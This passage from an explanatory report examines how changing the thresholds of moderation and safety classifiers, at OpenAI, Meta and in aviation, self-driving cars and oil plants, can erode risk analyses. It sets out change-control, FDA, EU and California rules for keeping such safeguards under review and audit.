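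OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers in its guide that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating. The guide's code examples request "omni-moderation-latest", a name that isn't tied to a particular version. The sample reply contains the same name, so developers might not be able to tell from their logs which version produced a score.

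OpenAI's moderation scores may drift less than Perspective's. Kivlichan, announcing the current model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, promises that scores will be significantly more consistent across future versions. The model also seems to have stayed in service for a long time, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, dated June 2026, still describes the version from September 2024.

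Consistent scores don't guarantee a constant miss rate, because a new version may be better on some kinds of harm and worse on others. OpenAI's June document also doesn't give an initial miss rate. It summarises accuracy across all thresholds, with scores ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. The tests date from the model's release, so they don't cover newer material.

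### Meta's lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

Meta has both raised and lowered its thresholds. It moderates posts on Facebook and Instagram, not requests to an AI model, but it uses classifiers and thresholds in the same way.

Violent and graphic posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. Meta responded by lowering the thresholds at which its systems removed content from Israel and Gaza, in every language. The change covered the classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta accepted that it would remove more harmless posts in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It described the change as temporary, but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

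The consequences came before the Oversight Board, an independent body that can overturn Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* case concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems automatically removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. Meta restored the video with a warning screen only after the Board had picked the case. The company conceded that it could not tell whether the video broke the rule against showing internal organs.

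The Board criticised the lack of human review and found that the lower threshold may have made the problem worse. The case is weak evidence about the effect of the threshold, because Meta had rejected the appeal on the grounds that its classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rules, so the old threshold might have removed it too. It is much better evidence that an appeal doesn't check a classifier's decision if the same kind of score decides both the removal and the appeal.

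The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary measures that put safety first, but it objected to how they worked in November. Meta was still using thresholds it had chosen when the main challenge was attackers broadcasting their own atrocities. By then, people in Gaza were posting graphic videos to document what was happening to them, and journalists had little access.

Meta tried to soften the effect of wrong removals by withholding the usual account penalties when its systems removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board considered this helpful but insufficient, because the systems still removed the posts.

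In the same weeks, Meta also exempted some users from a rule. It had been removing videos that showed Hamas taking hostages, even if people shared them to condemn the attack. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that Meta began allowing such videos around 20 October, but only from accounts in its "cross-check" programme, which gives selected users extra human review. Other users had to wait until 16 November, and Meta didn't announce the change publicly until 5 December.

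Meta said it did not have enough staff to review such posts from everyone. The Oversight Board replied that Meta had always presented cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, not as looser rules for privileged users. For more than six weeks, anyone who assessed Meta's moderation from its public statements would have described rules that no longer applied to everyone.

### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025 and 2026

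Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, just before it announced higher thresholds, may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes its action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

Over the same period, the prevalence of two kinds of violating content rose slightly on Facebook. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how much violating content people still see after moderation, so it roughly measures the harm that a filter lets through.

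| Content on Facebook | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce enforcement mistakes |

Meta described both increases as small, which is true in absolute terms, but violent content rose by between 30% and 50%. Meta attributes part of that rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

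Meta made several other changes at the same time, so the effect of the thresholds cannot be isolated. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, added information to improve other classifiers and required more than one review before some removals. It also began to rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. The figures may also cover different places, because the halving applies to the United States, while Meta does not limit the prevalence figures to that country. If the prevalence figures are worldwide, they would dilute any increase confined to American users.

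The halving of mistakes is also ambiguous, because Meta counted mistakes rather than reporting an error rate, and it removed less content in many areas. A company that removes half as many posts makes half as many wrong removals even if its classifiers are no more accurate.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of its removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The mistake rate was estimated at one or two in ten in December 2024, so it could have fallen by anything from a little to more than half, though the estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal.

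Overall precision also depends mostly on the type of content Meta removes most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Overall precision could therefore be 91% even if precision on incitement were much lower. Precision also doesn't measure missed harm. In the worked example, it improved about sixfold while the harm getting through more than doubled.

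The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook kept changing, and each time Meta gave a different reason:

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
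| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months. Some of the increase comes from a change in measurement, since reviewers who label samples differently will find a different amount of violating content in the same posts. Real events surely matter as well, because wars produce graphic videos. Because the measurement, the thresholds and world events all changed together, nobody outside Meta can work out how much the higher thresholds reduced protection. Comparisons may get even harder, because Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

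The prevalence of other kinds of content fell. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook dropped from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, which Meta attributes to using language models to close gaps in enforcement. Overall precision held up during those months, which is consistent with better classifiers.

Meta also had two software faults that affected moderation. In early 2025, a bug reduced the amount of content that Facebook removed under its rules on organised hate. Late in 2025, another bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. With precision at 90%, false positives would double if the systems removed twice as much content, or if precision fell to 80% with removals unchanged. Meta didn't say which had happened.

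Outside reports are less favourable than Meta's own. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the company's systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to another AI system. Meta's count of false positives covers wrongly removed content, so it might not reflect these bans.

*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's reports show no comparable rise. Both could be right if the group counts comments as hateful that Meta's rules allow, because a company's figures leave out content its rules permit.

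### Nuisance alarms in aviation, self-driving cars and oil plants

Engineers weakened safeguards because of false alarms long before language models had content filters. One such safeguard was the radar software at Guam's airport, which was meant to warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground about 3 miles short of the airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died.

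NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, attributes the Guam accident mainly to the crew's handling of the approach. It also lists as a contributing factor that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had intentionally inhibited the warning system it ran there. FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a page about the accident, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason for inhibiting it.

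In a simulation after the crash, the system without the inhibition gave an alert about 64 seconds before impact. A controller would still have had to notice the alert and radio the crew in time. The FAA then surveyed air traffic staff and found that they disagreed about who had authority to adjust the warning's settings.

The FAA had reason to know the danger, because in 1989 an airliner descending towards Kansas City had struck transmission cables in an area where the same kind of warning was deliberately turned off to reduce false alerts. The NTSB had asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible.

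Uber's test cars had a similar weakness in 2018. When the self-driving system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

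In March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay left only 0.2 seconds of that. Even at 1.2 seconds, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system was designed to use, so removing the delay might not have prevented the collision, but it would have allowed an earlier warning.

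The delay made the human operator the main safeguard in an emergency, but she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, and she looked up about one second before impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. Anyone who assessed the car's safety from its equipment list would have counted two automatic braking systems, even though one was off and the other had a built-in delay.

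Unlike the two accident reports, *Best Practices in IPL Integrity Management* (2014), a conference paper on Kuwait Oil Company's safeguards, describes a formal risk analysis that went out of date. The company found the problem in the layer of protection analysis for its plants. A separate project to manage alarms had removed several of them and given others a lower priority, but the company's standard for risk analysis still allowed analysts to count those alarms as protection.

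The company also let senior operators alter some of its automatic safety functions, although the analysis had assumed that only the operations manager would approve changes. The paper concludes that these functions no longer deserved credit in the analysis, even though the equipment worked as before. By the same reasoning, a content filter could lose its credit as soon as more people can edit its threshold, whether or not they have done so.

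Some of the company's errors overstated the risk, because most of its risk workshops did not count the approved shut-off valves it had fitted in several plants. The paper reports no accident from any of these mismatches. Removing nuisance alarms may well have made the plants safer, because operators respond better to a few alarms that matter than to a constant stream. But the people who managed the alarms worked separately from those who maintained the risk analysis, and some of the analysis's assumptions had not changed for almost a decade.

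## Keeping the risk analysis in step with the threshold

A company can prevent most of these mismatches with change control, which requires staff to record, assess and approve a change to a safeguard before it takes effect. For a content filter, nobody should be able to loosen the threshold until someone has checked that the risk analysis still holds at the new setting.

### A working procedure

The filter should log its threshold and classifier version with every decision, so that an automatic check can compare them with the approved values. In the earlier example, the check would have raised an alert on the first request after the engineer changed the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09. Some vendors don't reveal which classifier version produced a score, but their customers can still detect a change by sending the same few hundred test items every day and comparing the scores.

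The risk analysis also has to point to the live setting. In *LOPA in Action*, Bridges and Casarez (2020) recommend that chemical plants record the tag number of the component behind each credited safeguard, and they report that many companies have no defined programme for maintaining the safeguards they credit. For a filter, engineers can record the name of the configuration setting in the FMEA row and cite that row in a comment beside the setting. Anyone who opens the file to change the threshold will then see that a risk analysis depends on it.

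Change control doesn't have to cover every filter. Bridges and Casarez would allow a plant to run a safeguard until it fails if the risk analysis gives it no credit and no credited safeguard relies on it. By the same rule, a team could adjust a filter for mild insults without change control if the filter appears nowhere in its risk analysis.

They also treat every bypass as part of the safeguard. A relief valve is useless if someone has left the shut-off valve next to it closed. Data from plants put the chance of that at 1% to 4%, so a plant can't claim that the relief valve fails only 1% of the time. If a share *b* of harmful requests bypasses a filter with miss rate *m*, the share that gets through is

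b + (1 − b) × m.

If exemptions and outages let 2% of harmful requests bypass the example filter, its miss rate rises only from 25% to 26.5%. The same bypass would nearly triple the miss rate of a filter that misses 1%, so exemptions and outages matter most for filters with low miss rates.

Before any change, the team should test the filter on a fixed set of harmful items and a fresh sample of harmless requests. If the harmful items stay the same, a different result on them must come from the filter. The harmless sample should be recent because the false-block rate depends on what users are sending now.

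If only the threshold changes, the team can reuse the stored scores of the harmful items, since the new misses are those scoring between the old and new thresholds. On 300 harmful items, raising the example threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 would add about 26 misses to the original 75. If the classifier is retrained, the team has to score every item again. Because attackers change their wording, the team should also keep a second test set of recent attacks and report the results for each set separately.

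The new version should then run on live traffic without acting on its results, as Anthropic's probe did in December 2025. The old filter keeps making the decisions while the team logs where the two disagree. For the change from 2.33 to 3.09, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the disputed requests would find about three harmful ones, but would probably find none in 1,000 allowed requests chosen at random. The trial can't show how users and attackers will react to the new filter, because they never encounter it.

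The procedure should require both the owner of the risk analysis and the product owner to approve a looser setting. The product owner shouldn't decide alone, because complaints about wrongly blocked requests are much easier to see than harm the filter missed.

Emergency changes need an expiry date, or they can stay in force for months, as Meta's temporary thresholds of October 2023 did. An emergency loosening can revert automatically on that date. An emergency tightening shouldn't, because the attack that prompted it may still be going on, so the system should alert the approvers beforehand and have them decide whether to keep it.

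### A pre-approved range

If every small adjustment needs a full review, staff will be tempted to skip it. A team can avoid this by approving a range of thresholds in advance. Suppose the risk analysis holds for miss rates up to 30% and the product team accepts a false-block rate of at most 1%. The example classifier meets both conditions at thresholds from 2.33 to 2.48. Over that range, its false-block rate falls from 1% to about 0.66%. Operators can move the threshold within the range and only have to record the change.

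Outside the range, the direction determines who has to decide:

| Proposed change | False-block rate | Miss rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 2.40 | 0.82% | 27% | Operators record it |
| Raise the threshold to 2.58 | 0.5% | 34% | The risk analysis reopens |
| Lower the threshold to 2.05 | 2% | 17% | The product team decides |
| Retrain, so that every score falls by 0.5, and keep 2.33 | 0.23% | 43% | The risk analysis reopens |
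| Retrain in the same way and reset the threshold to 1.83 | 1% | 25% | Operators record it once the tests confirm both rates |

The plan should define the range by error rates on named test material, because retraining changes the error rates that a given threshold produces. In the fourth row, the threshold of 2.33 is still within the old range, but the filter misses 43% of harmful requests.

New attacks can also push the miss rate out of the range without changing the false-block rate. If they lower the scores of harmful requests by 0.15, the filter misses 30% of them at the lowest threshold in the range and more at all the others. The team therefore has to keep testing the filter against recent attacks, even if it hasn't changed.

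Uncertainty in the test results narrows the range further. With 300 harmful items, a measured miss rate of 25% has a margin of about 5 percentage points, so only the lowest threshold passes. With 2,000 items, the measured miss rate can be as high as 28%, which allows false-block rates down to about 0.78%. A team that wants more freedom to adjust its filter needs more test items.

### The FDA's change plans for medical devices

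The most developed model for such a range comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before companies can sell them. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If its original application includes a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in that plan without applying again.

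Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 edition includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

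In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts, which a filter team could adapt:

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | Possible version for the example filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific planned changes | Move the threshold, provided the filter misses at most 30% and blocks at most 1% of harmless requests |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing against set criteria and releasing updates | The fixed harmful set, the fresh harmless sample and the trial on live traffic |
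| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Up to 34,000 fewer false blocks and 50 more misses a day |

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a content filter. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided that sensitivity (recall) stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the new version meets this condition, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases it without a new application.

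The manufacturer has to show statistically that any loss of sensitivity is smaller than the margin. The example filter's range works the same way, with a margin of 5 points below its approved recall of 75%. Raising a threshold uses up such a margin quickly, but retraining can lower the false-block rate much further within it. If retraining moved the centre of the example's harmful scores from 3 to 4, the false-block rate could fall to about 0.025% before recall dropped to 70%. The plan would have to explicitly allow both retraining and the lower false-block rate.

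The FDA also expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which prevents small losses from adding up. If a filter team allowed a 5-point loss per update but compared each version only with the previous one, six updates could all pass while raising the miss rate from 25% to 55%.

If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A manufacturer also needs a new application for a use outside the plan. In the alarm example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't claim this under the existing plan, which covers only detection.

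Even a planned change can fall outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently. In another example, a company that retrains software for recommending ventilator settings would need a new application if it had to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding which answers in the test data are correct. A filter team that relabels its test set of harmful content has the same problem, because it can no longer compare the new miss rate with the approved one.

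A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order, and it generally needs the FDA's authorisation to change the plan. This outside control is the biggest difference from content filters, whose plans usually get approval only from the company that runs them. Test results also go out of date faster for a filter than for a patient alarm, because attackers, unlike patients, try to avoid detection.

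The FDA's system is also fairly new. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the agency had authorised change plans for several types of application but had not authorised any AI device that adapts while in use.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code for advanced AI models and California's law both let companies decide how well their safeguards must work, and neither sets a maximum miss rate for filters. Both place duties on companies when things change.

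The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. The European Commission says this part is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code explains in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. The report also lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change.

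It is debatable whether loosening a separate filter counts as changing the model. The code covers models, not the systems built around them, so a company could argue that its classifier falls outside it. But the glossary treats versions with different safety mitigations as versions of the same model, and filtering requests and answers is one of the listed mitigations. Companies should also take into account surrounding software that affects how well mitigations work. The better reading is that a company whose justification relies on a 25% miss rate has to redo the assessment before raising the threshold to a setting with a 54% miss rate.

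The code doesn't define "materially". A company can remove much of the doubt by listing a measurable condition in its report, such as the filter missing more than 30% of a named test set. Meeting that condition would then be a reason to update the report, whether the cause was an edited threshold, a vendor's update or new attacks. If nobody changed the model deliberately, the company has a reasonable time to complete the update after it becomes aware of the problem.

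Signatories must also reassess their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective. One accepted way to divide responsibility is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. That supports having a second person approve a looser filter. The Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

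### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Raising a filter's threshold doesn't change the framework unless the framework specifies how well the filter has to work. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a substantially modified model, but its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

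A developer with a vague framework could therefore loosen a filter without announcing it. The law still bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it raised the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 and then repeated an old claim that the filter stops 75% of harmful requests, it might break that rule. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a log showing the new threshold would make that defence harder to argue. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

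### Company frameworks

OpenAI wrote a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), to cover both sets of rules. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification may stop holding. The framework's risk tiers mostly describe what a model can do, so a looser filter wouldn't by itself put a model in a higher tier. But it would increase the remaining risk, which OpenAI also has to judge acceptable.

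Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

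Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026) and publishes successive versions with the changes marked. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits, regardless of what competitors do, to at least a set level of protection, including classifiers, for models that reach certain capabilities in chemical and biological weapons. However, a company can set almost any threshold and still keep a promise to run classifiers, unless the promise also specifies a miss rate.

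### Urgent fixes

A team under attack may not have time to wait for approval. If attackers find a wording that the filter misses, more harm gets through with every hour of review.

The procedure can allow for this by treating tightening and loosening differently. Staff on duty should be able to lower the threshold or return to the last approved version immediately, and have the change reviewed afterwards. The FDA likewise asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. The EU's rule on deliberate changes shouldn't delay tightening, because a stricter filter doesn't weaken the argument that the risk is acceptable.

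A new classifier trained to stop a particular attack may miss other harm that the old one caught, so switching to it doesn't necessarily make the filter stricter. In an emergency, the team can run both and block a request if either flags it. The filter then catches everything the old one did, but it also wrongly blocks more requests.

Only a loosening beyond the approved range has to wait for review. If reviewing a change from 2.33 to 3.09 takes a week, the filter blocks about 630,000 harmless requests during that week that the higher threshold would have allowed, but it also stops about 2,000 more harmful ones. A team that finds this delay unacceptable should seek approval for a wider range in advance.

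### What to publish and what to show auditors

Publishing a filter's full record could help attackers, because miss rates by subject and language show where the filter is weakest. The threshold alone reveals little to someone who can't see the scores. But if the company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell when an old miss rate no longer applies.

Confidential disclosure resolves much of this conflict, and the EU's code already provides for it. The AI Office receives the company's report with only the redactions that national security laws require, and gets updates within five business days. If the company must publish a summary, it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards.

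California also lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state's confidential channel for risk assessments is less useful here because it covers a developer's internal use of its models, not filters for customers.

A company could publish its overall error rates and the dates of the test and each later change. Auditors would also get the thresholds, the detailed miss rates and the test items. Standards for these auditors are still developing. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

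An auditor who sees the record once can't tell whether someone changes the filter the next day. Bridges and Casarez describe a typical schedule of a first audit after one year and then one every five years, which is far too infrequent for a setting that an engineer can edit in a minute. An auditor with access to the decision logs could instead check the threshold on 20 random dates each year. If the filter had been outside its approved range for a tenth of the year, these checks would have an 88% chance of catching it. They would usually miss a change that lasted only a day, so the company still needs the automatic check on every decision.
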